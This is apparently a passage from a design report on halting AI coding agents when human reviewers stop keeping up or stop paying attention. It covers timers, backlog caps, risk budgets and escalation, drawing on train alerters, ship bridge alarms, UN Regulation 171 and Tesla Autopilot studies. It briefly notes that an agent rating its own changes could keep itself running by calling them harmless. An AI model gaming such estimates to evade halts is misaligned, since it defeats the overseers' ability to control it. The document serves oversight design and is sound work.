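| Timer that shortens with speed | How much it produces between two signs of the reviewer | How much unread work builds up while the signs keep coming |
| Cap on unreviewed items | The size of the backlog | How large or dangerous each item is |
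| Limit on unreviewed value or risk | The estimated harm in the backlog | Any harm that the estimate misses |

### Fixed timers

GitHub, a website that hosts many open-source projects, applies a fixed timer to Dependabot. Dependabot is a conventional program, not an AI agent, that proposes updates to the outside software a project relies on. It submits each update as a *pull request*, a proposed change that waits until someone merges it into the code or closes it. According to GitHub's *Dependabot update pull requests no longer generated*, Dependabot pauses once one of its pull requests has been open for more than 90 days and nobody has responded to Dependabot in that time. Merging or closing any of its pull requests counts as a response, and so does changing its settings. It resumes as soon as someone interacts with one of its pull requests.

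A 90-day timer may suit Dependabot, which proposes updates only when outside software changes. At 40 pull requests a day, a coding agent would open 3,600 before the same timer stopped it, and closing just one of them would restart the agent.

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running AI agents on a schedule or in response to events in a project, has tighter time limits. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* gives a default limit of 20 minutes for each agent run. A project's maintainers can also set a deadline, such as a week away, after which the agent starts no new runs. This is a form of *expiring authority*, permission to act that ends at a set time unless a person renews it. The deadline guarantees that a forgotten agent eventually stops. But it doesn't depend on whether anyone reviews the agent's work, so the agent can run unreviewed until the deadline and will stop then even if its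 reviewer has read everything.

The same system can limit how often one user starts an agent, for instance to five runs an hour. This limit slows the growth of a backlog but does not stop it. At that rate, one outside user could start 300 runs in the 60 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning.

### The alerter formula

A timer that suits a slow machine is too loose for a fast one. The US rule on locomotive alerters, as reproduced by FindLaw, deals with this by dividing a constant by the train's speed:

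seconds of inactivity before the alarm = 2400 ÷ speed in miles per hour

The alarm must come within 10 seconds of a target time, calculated in seconds as 2400 divided by the train's speed in miles per hour. The target is 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph. The train covers two-thirds of a mile in that time at any speed, because the target time is inversely proportional to speed. With the 10-second tolerance, the alarm at 60 mph may come after 30 to 50 seconds, or between half a mile and five-sixths of a mile.

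A distance limit fixes only how far the train travels before the warning. The train keeps moving while the engineer has time to respond, and if nobody does, it still has to brake. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a fast train travels further than a slow one with nobody in control. Agents have a milder version of this problem, since work already in progress may continue after a stop. For example, GitHub's *Ephemerals* explains that when a deadline in GitHub's system passes, no new run can start but existing runs continue to the end.

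The formula works badly at very low speeds. At 5 mph it would allow eight minutes of inactivity, which the Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Safety Standards* (2012) permitted when first published in April of that year. The Association of American Railroads, whose own standard had a maximum of about 120 seconds, petitioned for a change. In December the agency's revised *Locomotive Safety Standards* (2012) set a flat 120 seconds for speeds below 20 mph, again plus or minus 10 seconds.

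The agency cited a 2011 rear-end collision at Red Oak, Iowa, that killed two people. The collision happened at about 23 mph, roughly seven seconds before the alerter was due to sound. The agency acknowledged that neither version of the rule would have prevented the deaths, but saw the case as evidence that a few seconds can matter even at low speed.

The railroads had also asked to sound alerters at any speed more often than the formula requires, but the agency refused this for trains going 20 mph or faster. At 60 mph, an alerter therefore breaks the rule if it sounds after 20 seconds or if it waits a full minute. Designers of stop rules for agents would do well to set a minimum interval too, because a very short timer, though it seems cautious, can train people to silence the alarm without thinking.

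### From distance to output

The same reasoning gives a timer for an agent, with output in place of distance:

allowed silence = tolerable unreviewed output ÷ output rate

Suppose a firm can tolerate 20 changes made while nobody is watching. An agent that makes 5 changes an hour may then run for four hours without any activity from its reviewer, and one that makes 40 an hour may run for 30 minutes. Four agents with the same reviewer, each making 10 changes an hour, also get 30 minutes because together they make 40. The firm has to use a recently measured rate, because an agent may make two changes in one hour and sixty in the next. Slow agents also need a maximum time limit, as slow trains do. Without one, an agent making one change a week could run for 20 weeks before anyone had to look at it.

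A timer can show that a reviewer is present, but only a count of the backlog can show whether they are keeping up. A train's alerter can restart from zero whenever the engineer touches a control because track the train has passed safely needs no further attention. An agent's unread changes, however, are still unread after the reviewer presses a key. If the reviewer presses a key every 25 minutes and reads nothing, the 30-minute timer never runs out, and after eight hours the faster agent has left 320 unread changes.

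### How often to check for attention

The tolerable amount of unreviewed output is a judgement, and some firms would rather work from costs. Suppose a system checks the reviewer's attention every T hours and halts the agent if the reviewer fails. Let each check cost k, including the interruption, so that checking costs k/T per hour. The reviewer stops paying attention ν times per hour on average, and each hour of unreviewed work does an expected harm of H. A lapse is equally likely to begin at any moment between two checks, so on average it lasts half an interval, T/2, before a check reveals it. The total cost per hour is

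k/T + νHT/2

Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. The sum is lowest where its derivative, −k/T² + νH/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2k/νH)

Suppose a check costs $1, about a minute of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. Suppose also that lapses occur 0.02 times per hour, or once in 50 hours, and that a lapse does $400 of harm for each hour it goes undetected. Then T = √(2 ÷ 8) = 0.5, or a check every half hour. The checks cost $2 an hour, and undetected lapses do another $2 of harm an hour on average.

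These figures are made up, and a firm would struggle to estimate ν or H for its own reviewers. But the interval doesn't have to be exact. Checking every 15 minutes or every hour costs $5 an hour in total, only a quarter more than the best interval. Because the interval depends on the square root of H, an estimate of H that is four times too high makes the interval only half as long as it should be.

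Because the cost formula uses a square root, it shortens the interval less for a faster agent than the formula for train alerters does. If the agent works four times as fast and H rises to $1,600, the best interval falls from 30 minutes to 15, while a rule modelled on the alerter would cut it to seven and a half. The alerter formula holds exposure constant regardless of what the checks cost, whereas the cost formula allows more exposure from a faster agent because holding it constant would require many more checks. A firm with a fixed limit on the unreviewed work it can tolerate should use the shorter of the two intervals.

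The derivation assumes that every check catches a lapse under way. If each check catches it with probability q, the lapse lasts on average T/2 until the first check and another (1 − q)/q intervals after that, for a total of T(1/q − 1/2).

Suppose that half-hourly checks catch every lapse, but that checks every ten minutes become so routine that reviewers who have stopped reading still pass four out of five. Lapses then last an average of 15 minutes with half-hourly checks and 45 minutes with ten-minute checks. In the example above, switching from half-hourly to ten-minute checks would triple the total cost, from $4 to $12 an hour.

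A designer could easily miss this by measuring the one-in-five catch rate, treating it as fixed and recalculating the best interval. The result, T = √(1 ÷ (8 × 4.5)), or ten minutes, would seem to confirm the setting that had dulled the reviewer's attention.

The evidence on whether frequent checks dull attention is mixed. Anthropic's testers were less likely to refuse the planted dangerous command after many prompts, but the short, regular interruptions in Jenkins's experiment slowed the decline in people's performance. Interruptions may well do more good when they give reviewers a rest than when they give them another prompt to answer. A firm can test whether frequent checks dull its own reviewers' attention by varying the interval between checks and comparing how many planted errors the reviewers catch at each setting.

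### Capping the backlog

Timers do little for a reviewer who is attentive but cannot keep up, a common problem in software. In *Sustaining open source in the age of generative AI* (2026), the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, complains that "while output scales infinitely, review does not".

*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median review duration rose by 441.5%, and the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%. Osmani points out that Faros sells products in this market. The comparison is not an experiment, but it fits his explanation that people fell behind on reviews without anyone deciding to stop.

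Manufacturers have long dealt with this kind of imbalance by limiting work in progress. In a *kanban* system, which Toyota developed for its factories, a stage of production stops when the next stage has enough work waiting. The same rule would halt an agent when the backlog reaches a cap and restart it when the reviewer has reduced the backlog to a lower level.

If an agent produces 40 items a day and a reviewer can properly check 25, the backlog grows by 15 a day. With a limit of 50 unreviewed items, the agent first halts after 50 ÷ 15 = 3.3 days. If it restarts once the reviewer has cut the backlog to 10, the halt lasts 40 ÷ 25 = 1.6 days. After that, the agent alternates between running for 40 ÷ 15 = 2.7 days and halting for 1.6 days.

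In each run the agent makes about 107 items, and a run and a halt together take about 4.3 days, so its long-run output is 25 items a day. This is exactly what the reviewer can check. To see that the cap has nothing to do with it, let the agent produce p items a day and the reviewer check r, with a stop at C items and a restart at R. A run lasts (C − R)/(p − r) days and a halt lasts (C − R)/r days. Average output per day is therefore

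[p(C − R)/(p − r)] ÷ [(C − R)/(p − r) + (C − R)/r] = r

The factor C − R cancels. Raising the cap lets more unreviewed work build up and makes each item wait longer, but the agent gets no more done:

| Stop at | Restart at | Days running | Days halted | Output per day | Longest wait for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 25 | 0.8 days |
| 50 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 25 | 2 days |
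| 100 | 10 | 6 | 3.6 | 25 | 4 days |
| 200 | 10 | 12.7 | 7.6 | 25 | 8 days |

The waits are for a reviewer who takes the oldest item first. With no cap, 900 items would be waiting after 60 working days, and a new item would wait 36 working days for review. By then the surrounding code would have changed, and some items would no longer fit it.

Based on the last column, a firm could set the cap by multiplying the number of items the reviewer can check in a day by the longest wait, in days, that it will accept. If changes go stale after two days and the reviewer checks 25 a day, the cap should be 50.

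A cap on the backlog also stops the agent when the reviewer disappears. If the reviewer leaves with 10 items waiting, an agent that adds 40 items a day reaches a cap of 50 in one day, and an agent twice as fast reaches it in half a day. The cap therefore works like a timer that adjusts to the agent's speed, except that the reviewer can't reset it by pressing a key.

Output equals review capacity only if the reviewer never runs out of work, which is why the agent restarts when the backlog falls to 10 rather than zero. If the cap were very low and the agent took hours to get going, the reviewer would be left idle and output would fall below 25 a day.

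The effect of a cap also depends on when the work goes live. If nothing goes live before review, the firm loses almost nothing by halting the agent, because the extra 15 items a day would only have joined the queue. If the agent's changes go live immediately and the reviewer checks them afterwards, the cap cuts the number reaching customers from 40 a day to 25. The firm then loses 15 changes a day that nobody would have had time to check.

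A backlog cap depends on the reviewer continuing to check 25 items properly, and this condition is the most likely to fail. A reviewer who wants to keep the agent running can easily get around the cap by approving 15 items a day unread, which holds the backlog steady so that the agent never stops. Faros recorded a rise in unreviewed merges, which suggests that people under pressure will approve work unread even without the incentive a cap adds. A backlog cap therefore needs a separate test of whether the reviewer is reading, such as planted errors.

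### Weighing what is in the backlog

A limit based on the number of items counts a spelling correction the same as a change to the payment system. It also encourages bundling, because a developer allowed three open pull requests can put ten changes into each. Osmani argues that the amount of review a change needs depends largely on its "blast radius", meaning what happens when it breaks.

A limit can be set on unreviewed risk. For each unreviewed item, the system could estimate the probability p that it contains a harmful fault and the harm h that the fault would cause, then halt the agent before the sum of p × h across these items exceeds the limit. Contactless bank cards work similarly, asking for a PIN once the payments since the last PIN add up to a certain sum.

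Suppose an agent must halt when the expected damage from its unreviewed changes exceeds $1,000. A change to the login code with a 2% chance of causing $20,000 of damage adds $400, so two could wait for review but a third would halt the agent. A correction to the documentation with a 1% chance of causing $100 of damage adds $1, so a thousand could wait. No reviewer wants that many corrections to review, so a firm would also need to limit the number of changes waiting.

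The estimates are the weak point, because an agent that rates its own changes can keep itself running by rating them all as harmless. It is safer to rely on facts that other software can establish, such as which files a change touches and whether it is reversible.

Adding up expected harm also hides how bad the worst case is. If an agent misunderstands a requirement, all fifty of its unreviewed changes may be wrong together. A command with a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying a million-dollar database adds only $1,000 to the total, and would fit under the limit if nothing else were waiting. Alexey Grigorev lost his live website to one such command, when his backlog would have been far below any cap. The limit for unreviewed actions like that is zero, so a person has to approve each one in advance.

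GitHub Agentic Workflows draws a line of this kind by file type. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, by default the system refuses an agent's changes to lists of outside software, the agent's own instruction files and the project's security settings. Maintainers can have it ask a person to review such changes instead. This is much cruder than a running total of expected harm, but it requires no estimates and the agent has no say in it.

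### Caps that projects use

Open-source projects began capping the number of pull requests largely because of AI-written code. The most extreme case is OpenClaw, the agent software behind MJ Rathbun. *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw* (Bathija, 2026) reports that the project received two pull requests a week in December and 3,400 a week by February. The share that maintainers merged fell from about 48% to less than 9.3%. One contributor submitted 106 in one day, typically three seconds apart. Bathija works for Greptile, which sells AI code review, but counts like these leave little room for interpretation.

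OpenClaw's automated checks (*CI*) close a new pull request if its author has more than 10 active ones. In June 2026 GitHub offered every project a similar control, which lets maintainers choose how many pull requests an outside contributor may have open at once and exempt people they trust (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Pull requests that an AI agent opens count toward the limit, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*.

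WooCommerce, which makes open-source software for online shops, set its limit at three in July 2026, citing contributions that seemed to be AI-generated without enough human checking. GitHub's control excludes drafts, which are pull requests marked as unfinished. A WooCommerce developer later reported that the project had extended its limit to drafts because some people were opening several at a time.

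Jenkins, an open-source tool for automating software builds, limits how many pull requests a contributor may have open to 1 + √(merged pull requests), rounded down. A newcomer may have one open, someone with four merged may have three, and someone with a hundred may have eleven. daniel-beck, who posted the rule for the project, mentions many new contributors but not AI. The idea would still suit an agent whose earlier work has passed careful review. But merged work is a good record only if somebody read it before merging, and a reviewer who approves everything would also raise the agent's limit.

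All of these caps apply to each contributor, so they don't limit the total number of pull requests reviewers face. OpenClaw's limit of 10 would have stopped the contributor who sent 106, but 340 people could still send ten each, for a total of 3,400. GitHub acknowledges that a cap in one project also doesn't help when somebody sends pull requests to hundreds of projects at once.

In January 2026 a contributor to the Odoo community, which maintains add-ons for a business software package, suggested limiting each project to a total of about 10 open pull requests, none older than about four months. Heinz (2026), in *Reciprocity in PR opening vs reviews; banning contributors*, called this "basically kanban" and offered to take part in a trial. The cap would limit the total number of open requests, but a single fast agent could fill all ten places and shut everyone else out.

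A setting in GitHub Agentic Workflows comes closest to a backlog stop rule for an agent itself. GitHub's *Triggers* describes how the system searches the project before each run and skips the run if it finds too many matching items. The default threshold is one match, and one example skips the run when three or more pull requests match. GitHub suggests using the setting to avoid duplicate runs and to wait for other work to finish, but a maintainer can also cap the agent's backlog by making the setting search for the agent's own open pull requests.

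This cap has no separate restart level, so the agent can run again as soon as the reviewer clears one item. Open pull requests can also exceed the cap, because the system counts them only before a run. If the cap is three and two pull requests are already open, an agent that may open three per run can bring the total to five. The default of one pull request per run avoids this if runs don't overlap.

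GitHub's system can also close an agent's pull requests automatically if nobody acts on them within a set time. GitHub sets this limit at two days for jsweep, an agent that tidies code. If an agent opened one pull request a day and each expired after 14 days, about 14 at most would be waiting at any time. This limits the backlog safely because unread changes never take effect. But it doesn't make anyone review the work, since the agent keeps running even if a reviewer ignores it for months.

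The preprint server arXiv has responded to AI-written text by restricting what people may submit. According to The Decoder, its computer science section now relies on outside peer review to screen review articles and position papers, which AI can produce easily. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* reports a one-year ban for authors who leave obvious traces of unchecked AI text, introduced when monthly submissions had passed 30,000 for the first time. These restrictions may reduce the number of papers moderators receive, but they don't cap the number waiting for review.

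None of these thresholds has empirical support. No project has shown that its reviewers catch more faults with three pull requests open per contributor than with ten, and WooCommerce says it may change its number as it learns from the results. GitHub's evidence is praise from maintainers. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, said the limit had "helped us want to review pull requests again". His project had around 150 open pull requests in May, according to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, so his relief is believable. If reviewers are more willing to start, that is a benefit, but it doesn't show how carefully they read.

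The Federal Railroad Administration estimated that its much older alerter rule, which includes a test before departure, would cost $4.5 million over 20 years and prevent accidents worth $2.3 million, both in discounted dollars. Most freight locomotives already had alerters, so the estimate covers only the value of extending and standardising them.

Firms that run their own agents could do better than either at little expense. A firm could randomly assign teams a cap of 20 or 50, show both groups the same planted faults, and compare how many each group catches.

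## Warnings and escalation before the stop

Most systems warn the reviewer before halting an agent. A reviewer reading a long change may not touch the keyboard for ten minutes, so a system that halted the agent as soon as a timer ran out would often do so needlessly. The warning lets the reviewer show that they are present, and the system escalates only if nobody responds.

Warning people before stopping the system can avoid many needless stops, as a study of Tesla drivers illustrates. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who were new to Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed while the driver supervises. The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in 12,161 miles, but they left only 16 unanswered long enough for the car to slow down and shut Autopilot off. If the car had slowed at the first sign of inattention, it would have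 done so about every three miles.

A full warning sequence first alerts the person on duty, then summons someone else, and intervenes only if neither responds. Few systems include every step. A ship's bridge alarm summons other officers but does not control the engines. In a car, there is usually nobody else to summon, so the system goes from warning the driver to stopping the car.

An agent keeps making changes while the warnings sound. Suppose it makes 40 changes an hour and the first warning comes when a 30-minute timer runs out. It will have made 20 changes by then, and it will make another 10 if the warnings last 15 minutes. A firm that can tolerate only 20 unreviewed changes has to fit the warnings inside the 30 minutes.

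### The ship's bridge alarm

A ship on autopilot may have only one officer on the bridge at night, and nobody would notice if that officer fell asleep or collapsed. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, addressed this risk in resolution MSC.128(75). IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002) sets out what should happen if the officer does not respond:

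| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 to 12 minutes after the last reset | A light flashes on the bridge |
| 15 seconds later | An alarm sounds on the bridge |
| 15 seconds after that | An alarm sounds where the backup officer or the master is |
| 90 seconds after that | An alarm sounds where other crew members able to help are |

On larger ships the last delay can be up to three minutes, to give the backup officer or master time to reach the bridge. Ships that carry no passengers may call everyone at once.

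Each signal is harder to ignore than the last. An attentive officer who has had no reason to touch anything can respond to the flashing light before any alarm sounds. The bridge alarm should get the officer's attention without startling them, while alarms elsewhere on the ship have to be loud enough to wake people.

One press of a button cancels the alarm and starts a new quiet period. The buttons are allowed only in parts of the bridge with a proper view out, so an officer cannot silence the alarm from a cabin. Holding a button down does not postpone the next alarm, so wedging it in place does not work. The alarm also has to show when it has broken down or lost power.

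These rules put the officer where looking out is easy, but they cannot make the officer look. An officer who presses the button by reflex, as train drivers have done with alerters, will never trigger the call to a colleague. If the ship has the optional emergency call button, an officer who needs help can call for it without waiting for the sequence. A similar button could let reviewers of agents call for help when they realise they can no longer keep up.

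### Calling someone or stopping the machine

The bridge alarm leaves the ship on its course, probably for good reason. A large ship coasts a long way after its engines stop, loses the ability to steer as it slows, and then drifts. Other qualified officers on board can take over a ship that still works. There is also usually time to fetch them, although in a busy strait even three miles is far too long to wait. At 15 knots, a ship travels between 0.9 and 3.1 nautical miles from the last reset to the backup officer's alarm, depending on the quiet period.

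Summoning someone without stopping is the better design when stopping would be dangerous and a competent person can arrive before any harm is done. Stopping a car in motorway traffic is risky, but help may not arrive in time, because a car without an attentive driver can crash within seconds and often nobody else on board can drive. According to Mueller and colleagues, some cars both stop and summon help, placing an emergency call while they slow down.

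Coding agents usually fail both conditions, because halting one is normally safe and a substitute may take a long time to become useful. A colleague can answer a message within a minute but, like Bainbridge's plant operators, needs time to learn what has been happening, and the agent would keep adding to the backlog in the meantime. It seems better to halt the agent and call the colleague at the same time. The call then shortens the halt, and preventing harm doesn't depend on it. An agent halfway through moving a live database is more like the ship, because someone needs to be at the controls before it stops.

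### UN Regulation 171

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that apply in the European Union and Japan, among other places, but not in the United States. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible for the car. The original version, which took effect in September 2024, requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. The table shows the latest moment for each escalation step at speeds above 10 km/h, counted from the start of the lapse.

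| Step | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is watching the road | 5 seconds |
| Stronger warning, with sound or vibration | 15 or 20 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Order to take control | Not required | 13 seconds |
| Car begins to bring itself to a safe stop | 25 or 30 seconds | 18 seconds |

At 120 km/h, a car covers 600 metres in those 18 seconds. Manufacturers may warn sooner, skip steps or start with a later one.

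The driver has to do more to end the later warnings. The first hands-on request ends when the driver puts a hand on the wheel. An eyes-on request ends when the driver looks back at the road for at least 200 milliseconds, and looking at the dashboard does not count. The order to take control ends only when the driver is steering without help. Because 200 milliseconds is so short, manufacturers also have to deal with drivers who keep glancing away, for instance by requiring a longer look back or by warning them immediately the next time.

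Two other provisions would transfer well to agents. While a warning about the driver's attention is showing, the car may not begin a manoeuvre such as a lane change. An agent could likewise continue with harmless work during a warning but not start anything it cannot undo, so less time would be lost waiting for an answer. The regulation also requires a *lockout*, which prevents the driver from using the system again until they restart the car. The lockout must apply, at the latest, once the driver's inattention has caused the car to begin a second automatic stop.

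The limits are much tighter than those in the older UN Regulation 79, which monitored only the driver's hands. Mütze (2024), in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, explains that the older rule allowed 15 seconds with hands off the wheel before a visual warning, 30 before a sound and 60 before the system switched itself off. At 120 km/h, a car could travel two kilometres before the system switched off.

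Before the vote, Mütze, who works for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a group that campaigns for safer roads, argued that five seconds was still too long to let drivers look away before a warning. He cited a 2006 study in which glances away from the road of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. A separate EU rule on distraction requires a warning after 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, with 1.5 seconds more in exceptional situations. Mütze wanted a limit of 3.5 seconds or, preferably, two, but UNECE kept five. A two-second limit matches the crash evidence better, but it would produce far more warnings, and drivers may get used to them.

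### The amendments of 2025 and 2026

UNECE has since relaxed the requirement to keep hands on the wheel. A first set of amendments became binding on September 26, 2025 (United Nations, 2025). UNECE's summary of the proposal (2024) describes provisions for systems that start manoeuvres on their own or do not ask the driver to hold the wheel.

A UNECE committee adopted a second set of amendments in June 2026, according to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). According to ETSC's *Briefing* (2026), they let a car on a motorway start overtaking on its own while the driver's hands are off the wheel. On other roads the car may also start manoeuvres itself, but the driver has to keep hold of the wheel. The amendments also strengthen driver monitoring.

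On motorways, the main evidence of attention is now where the driver is looking. ETSC objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. This is hard to dispute, since Regulation 171 itself states that monitoring systems cannot directly detect mental disengagement. But holding the wheel doesn't prove that a driver is thinking about the road either, and drivers have fooled hand sensors by hanging weights on the wheel. The case for keeping the hands check is that a driver holding the wheel can act sooner.

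ETSC also knows of no data showing that the earlier safeguards are good enough in real traffic. China's representative asked about such evidence at a UNECE meeting in January 2026, and Norway's raised a similar question. According to UNECE's *UN R171* (2026), the head of the task force replied that each set of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the last one. That does not answer the question about evidence. Norway welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the rules were bringing driver assistance too close to automated driving.

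Some countries have gone further than the amendments. On April 10, 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority provisionally approved Tesla's "FSD (Supervised)". ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* describes the system as allowing hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads. The system tracks the driver's eyes and temporarily locks out persistently inattentive drivers. By the end of June, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had recognised the approval. ETSC (2026) asked other governments to wait for published evidence that drivers do not start to over-rely on the system during months of ordinary use. ETSC's language is often alarmist, but this request is sensible because drivers change their behaviour as they learn how a system behaves.

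Many experienced users of coding agents have made a similar move without any regulator, and no camera checks whether they are watching.

### What drivers learned from Autopilot

Mueller and colleagues, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied what happens to warnings over time. They used data from volunteers who, after an hour and a half of training, each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 as their own car for four weeks. At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by whether the driver applied some turning force to the steering wheel.

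Autopilot first warned the driver silently, with a small grey icon, a line of text and a flashing blue light, for up to 15 seconds. It then showed a red icon and sounded a single tone, followed by two tones. Finally, the tone became continuous, the car slowed, and the driver lost Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Drivers usually responded quickly. The silent warnings lasted three seconds on average, and 98% of all warnings ended at that stage.

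| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent warnings per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |

Drivers got better at stopping the warnings early, but they also triggered more of them. In the seconds around the silent warnings, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose 33 percentage points from week 1 to week 4. The share they spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose 9 points, as did the share they spent on things like phones and food. Once a warning ended, they took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner than they had at first.

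Silent warnings got about 0.4 seconds shorter after the first week, and Mueller and colleagues say drivers learned to respond faster. But drivers whose hands were off the wheel took 2.8 seconds to put one back in both week 1 and week 4, so the improvement may have come partly from drivers who already had a hand on the wheel and had learned to nudge it.

Autopilot often warned drivers who were following its instructions, because its sensor measures turning force and cannot detect a hand that is merely resting on the wheel. In about half of the silent warnings for which the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel. The same was true in eight of the nine lockouts that the researchers could check. Drivers also stopped 126 warnings with a knee or another part of the body, which Autopilot should not have accepted.

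The warnings took attention away from the road. Drivers spent 77% of their time looking at the road just before a silent warning and 56% during it. The share spent looking at the central display rose from 12% to 32%, because drivers had to look there to see what they needed to do.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that escalating warnings change drivers' behaviour, both in the moment and over several weeks, and that long lapses became rarer. They also conclude that drivers learned how long they could do something else before the consequences became unpleasant, and filled that time. This may still be an improvement, because longer lapses carry more risk. But IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them is of little use. IIHS president David Harkey said that if drivers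 learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that.

The study does not establish whether the drivers ended up safer. It had no group without warnings, so some of the change may come from drivers getting used to a new car, and it covered behaviour only around the warnings. The evidence on lockouts is even weaker, because 12 of the 16 lockouts involved one driver. That driver had fewer as the weeks went by, which is encouraging. Two drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on within two seconds of losing it, so they may not have seen or understood the message.

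Mueller and colleagues suggest that warnings should start earlier, escalate faster and adapt to drivers who keep triggering them. They have not tested this. Unless the sensor improves first, starting earlier would produce more warnings for people whose hands are already on the wheel.

A companion study gave 29 people a 2017 Volvo S90 with a similar system, Pilot Assist, for four weeks. According to IIHS, they ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the system on than off. Two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, which had newer software with revised attention reminders, did not become more distracted, but its members were distracted more than 30% of the time from the start. They also drove more on highways, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the new reminders.

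In the *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, 120 drivers borrowed ten vehicles and covered about 70,000 miles with steering and speed assistance both on. They did other things while driving, but this was unrelated to whether they were using the features, and they responded well when the car signaled them to intervene. Drivers' behavior may therefore vary a good deal with the car and with how researchers recruit them. This larger study gives some reason to doubt that automation always makes people more distracted, but it does not contradict the finding that Tesla's drivers learned the warnings.

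### Varying when the warning comes

None of these drivers or ships' officers was reviewing an agent's work, so everything that follows about reviewers is inference.

A reviewer who knows that a check comes every 30 minutes can answer one, leave for 29 minutes and never miss the next. If the system instead picks each interval uniformly at random between 10 and 50 minutes, the average is still 30, but a reviewer who leaves for 29 minutes after a check will miss the next one with probability (29 − 10) ÷ 40, or about 48%. A reviewer who does this five times has about a 4% chance of missing no checks.

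The drawback is that the longest interval rises from 30 minutes to 50. An agent that makes 40 changes an hour could make 33 in that time, compared with 20 in half an hour. A firm that cannot accept this could choose intervals between 10 and 30 minutes, but it would then interrupt its reviewers 50% more often.

Randomly timing checks helps only against people who predict them. Tesla drivers did not need to predict them, because the car prompted them to nudge the wheel. Autopilot's timing already varied with the road and the driver's behaviour, though not at random, and drivers adapted to it within weeks. Likewise, a reviewer who gets the warning as a phone notification can answer it from a restaurant whenever it arrives.

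A reviewer who needs twelve reminders in a day and answers each in three seconds would never trigger a halt under a rule that counts only unanswered reminders. A system can address this by also counting the reminders themselves. Regulation 171 covers a similar problem in its provision on drivers who keep glancing away. For a reviewer, the third reminder in a morning could halve the amount of unreviewed work the agent may leave until the next day. The firm should first check that its reminders mostly go to people who are absent. If half of them go to people who are quietly reading, as half of Tesla's went to people with a hand on the wheel, the rule will punish careful reviewers.

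### Asking for a response that involves the work

The easier a warning is to answer, the weaker the evidence that the person answering is paying attention. The ship's alarm can be reset only from a place with a view of the sea, and Regulation 171's last warning ends only when the driver is driving. A similar warning for a code reviewer would open the oldest unread change and clear only when the reviewer made a decision on it. Answering each warning would also remove one change from the backlog.

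Such a warning should appear next to the change, because one in a separate window could draw the reviewer's eyes away from the work, as Tesla's display drew drivers' eyes away from the road. The deadline must also leave enough time to judge the change. A driver can look up in a second, but a reviewer may need ten minutes, and a shorter deadline would encourage them to approve the change unread. Reviewers can do that whatever the deadline, so a firm would still need planted errors.

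### A named backup

The bridge alarm calls one or two specific people before it wakes the wider crew. A message to a channel of twenty developers reaches more people, but each can assume someone else will deal with it. The backup contact for an agent should be a specific person who is working at that hour, knows the project and has permission to halt or restart the agent.

If the reviewer misses one warning in ten and the backup misses one call in five, both will fail one time in fifty, provided their lapses are unrelated. But lapses are often related, because colleagues go to the same meetings and take the same public holidays, so a backup in another office or time zone helps more than one at the next desk.

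For an agent that makes 40 changes an hour, with a limit of 20 unreviewed changes made while nobody is watching, a sequence might look like this:

| Minutes without a response | What happens | Changes made so far |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | A silent notice appears beside the oldest unread change, and the agent starts nothing irreversible | about 13 |
| 25 | The reviewer gets a sound and a phone message | about 17 |
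| 30 | The agent halts, and the system calls the named backup | 20 |
| 60 | If the backup has not answered, the system calls the team's manager | 20 |

The times are only illustrative, and a firm would have to adjust them to its own agent and staff. The last call can wait because the agent has already stopped, unlike a moving ship, whose crew has to hurry.

If the system calls the backup several times a day, the backup will develop approval fatigue too and start dismissing the calls. Frequent calls are a sign that the reviewer has too much to read, and a second person can help with that only by taking over some of the reviewing. Many people who run agents, including MJ Rathbun's operator as far as anyone knows, work alone and have nobody to name as a backup. For them the sequence goes straight from the last warning to the halt, as it does in a car.

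## What halts, what continues, and how work resumes

If the reviewer doesn't answer the last warning, the system needs one rule for the action awaiting approval and another for the agent's other work in progress. Stopping everything is often right, but it can leave a database half changed or block an action that would have prevented harm.

### When nobody answers

A system can do four things with an unanswered request:

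| Outcome | What happens to the action | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The system cancels it | A needed action does not happen |
| Hold | It waits until someone answers | The agent may stall, and the request may be out of date by the time someone approves it |
| Pass on | Another person receives the request | That person may know less about the work, or may not answer either |
| Proceed | It goes ahead as if someone had approved it | Nobody has checked it |

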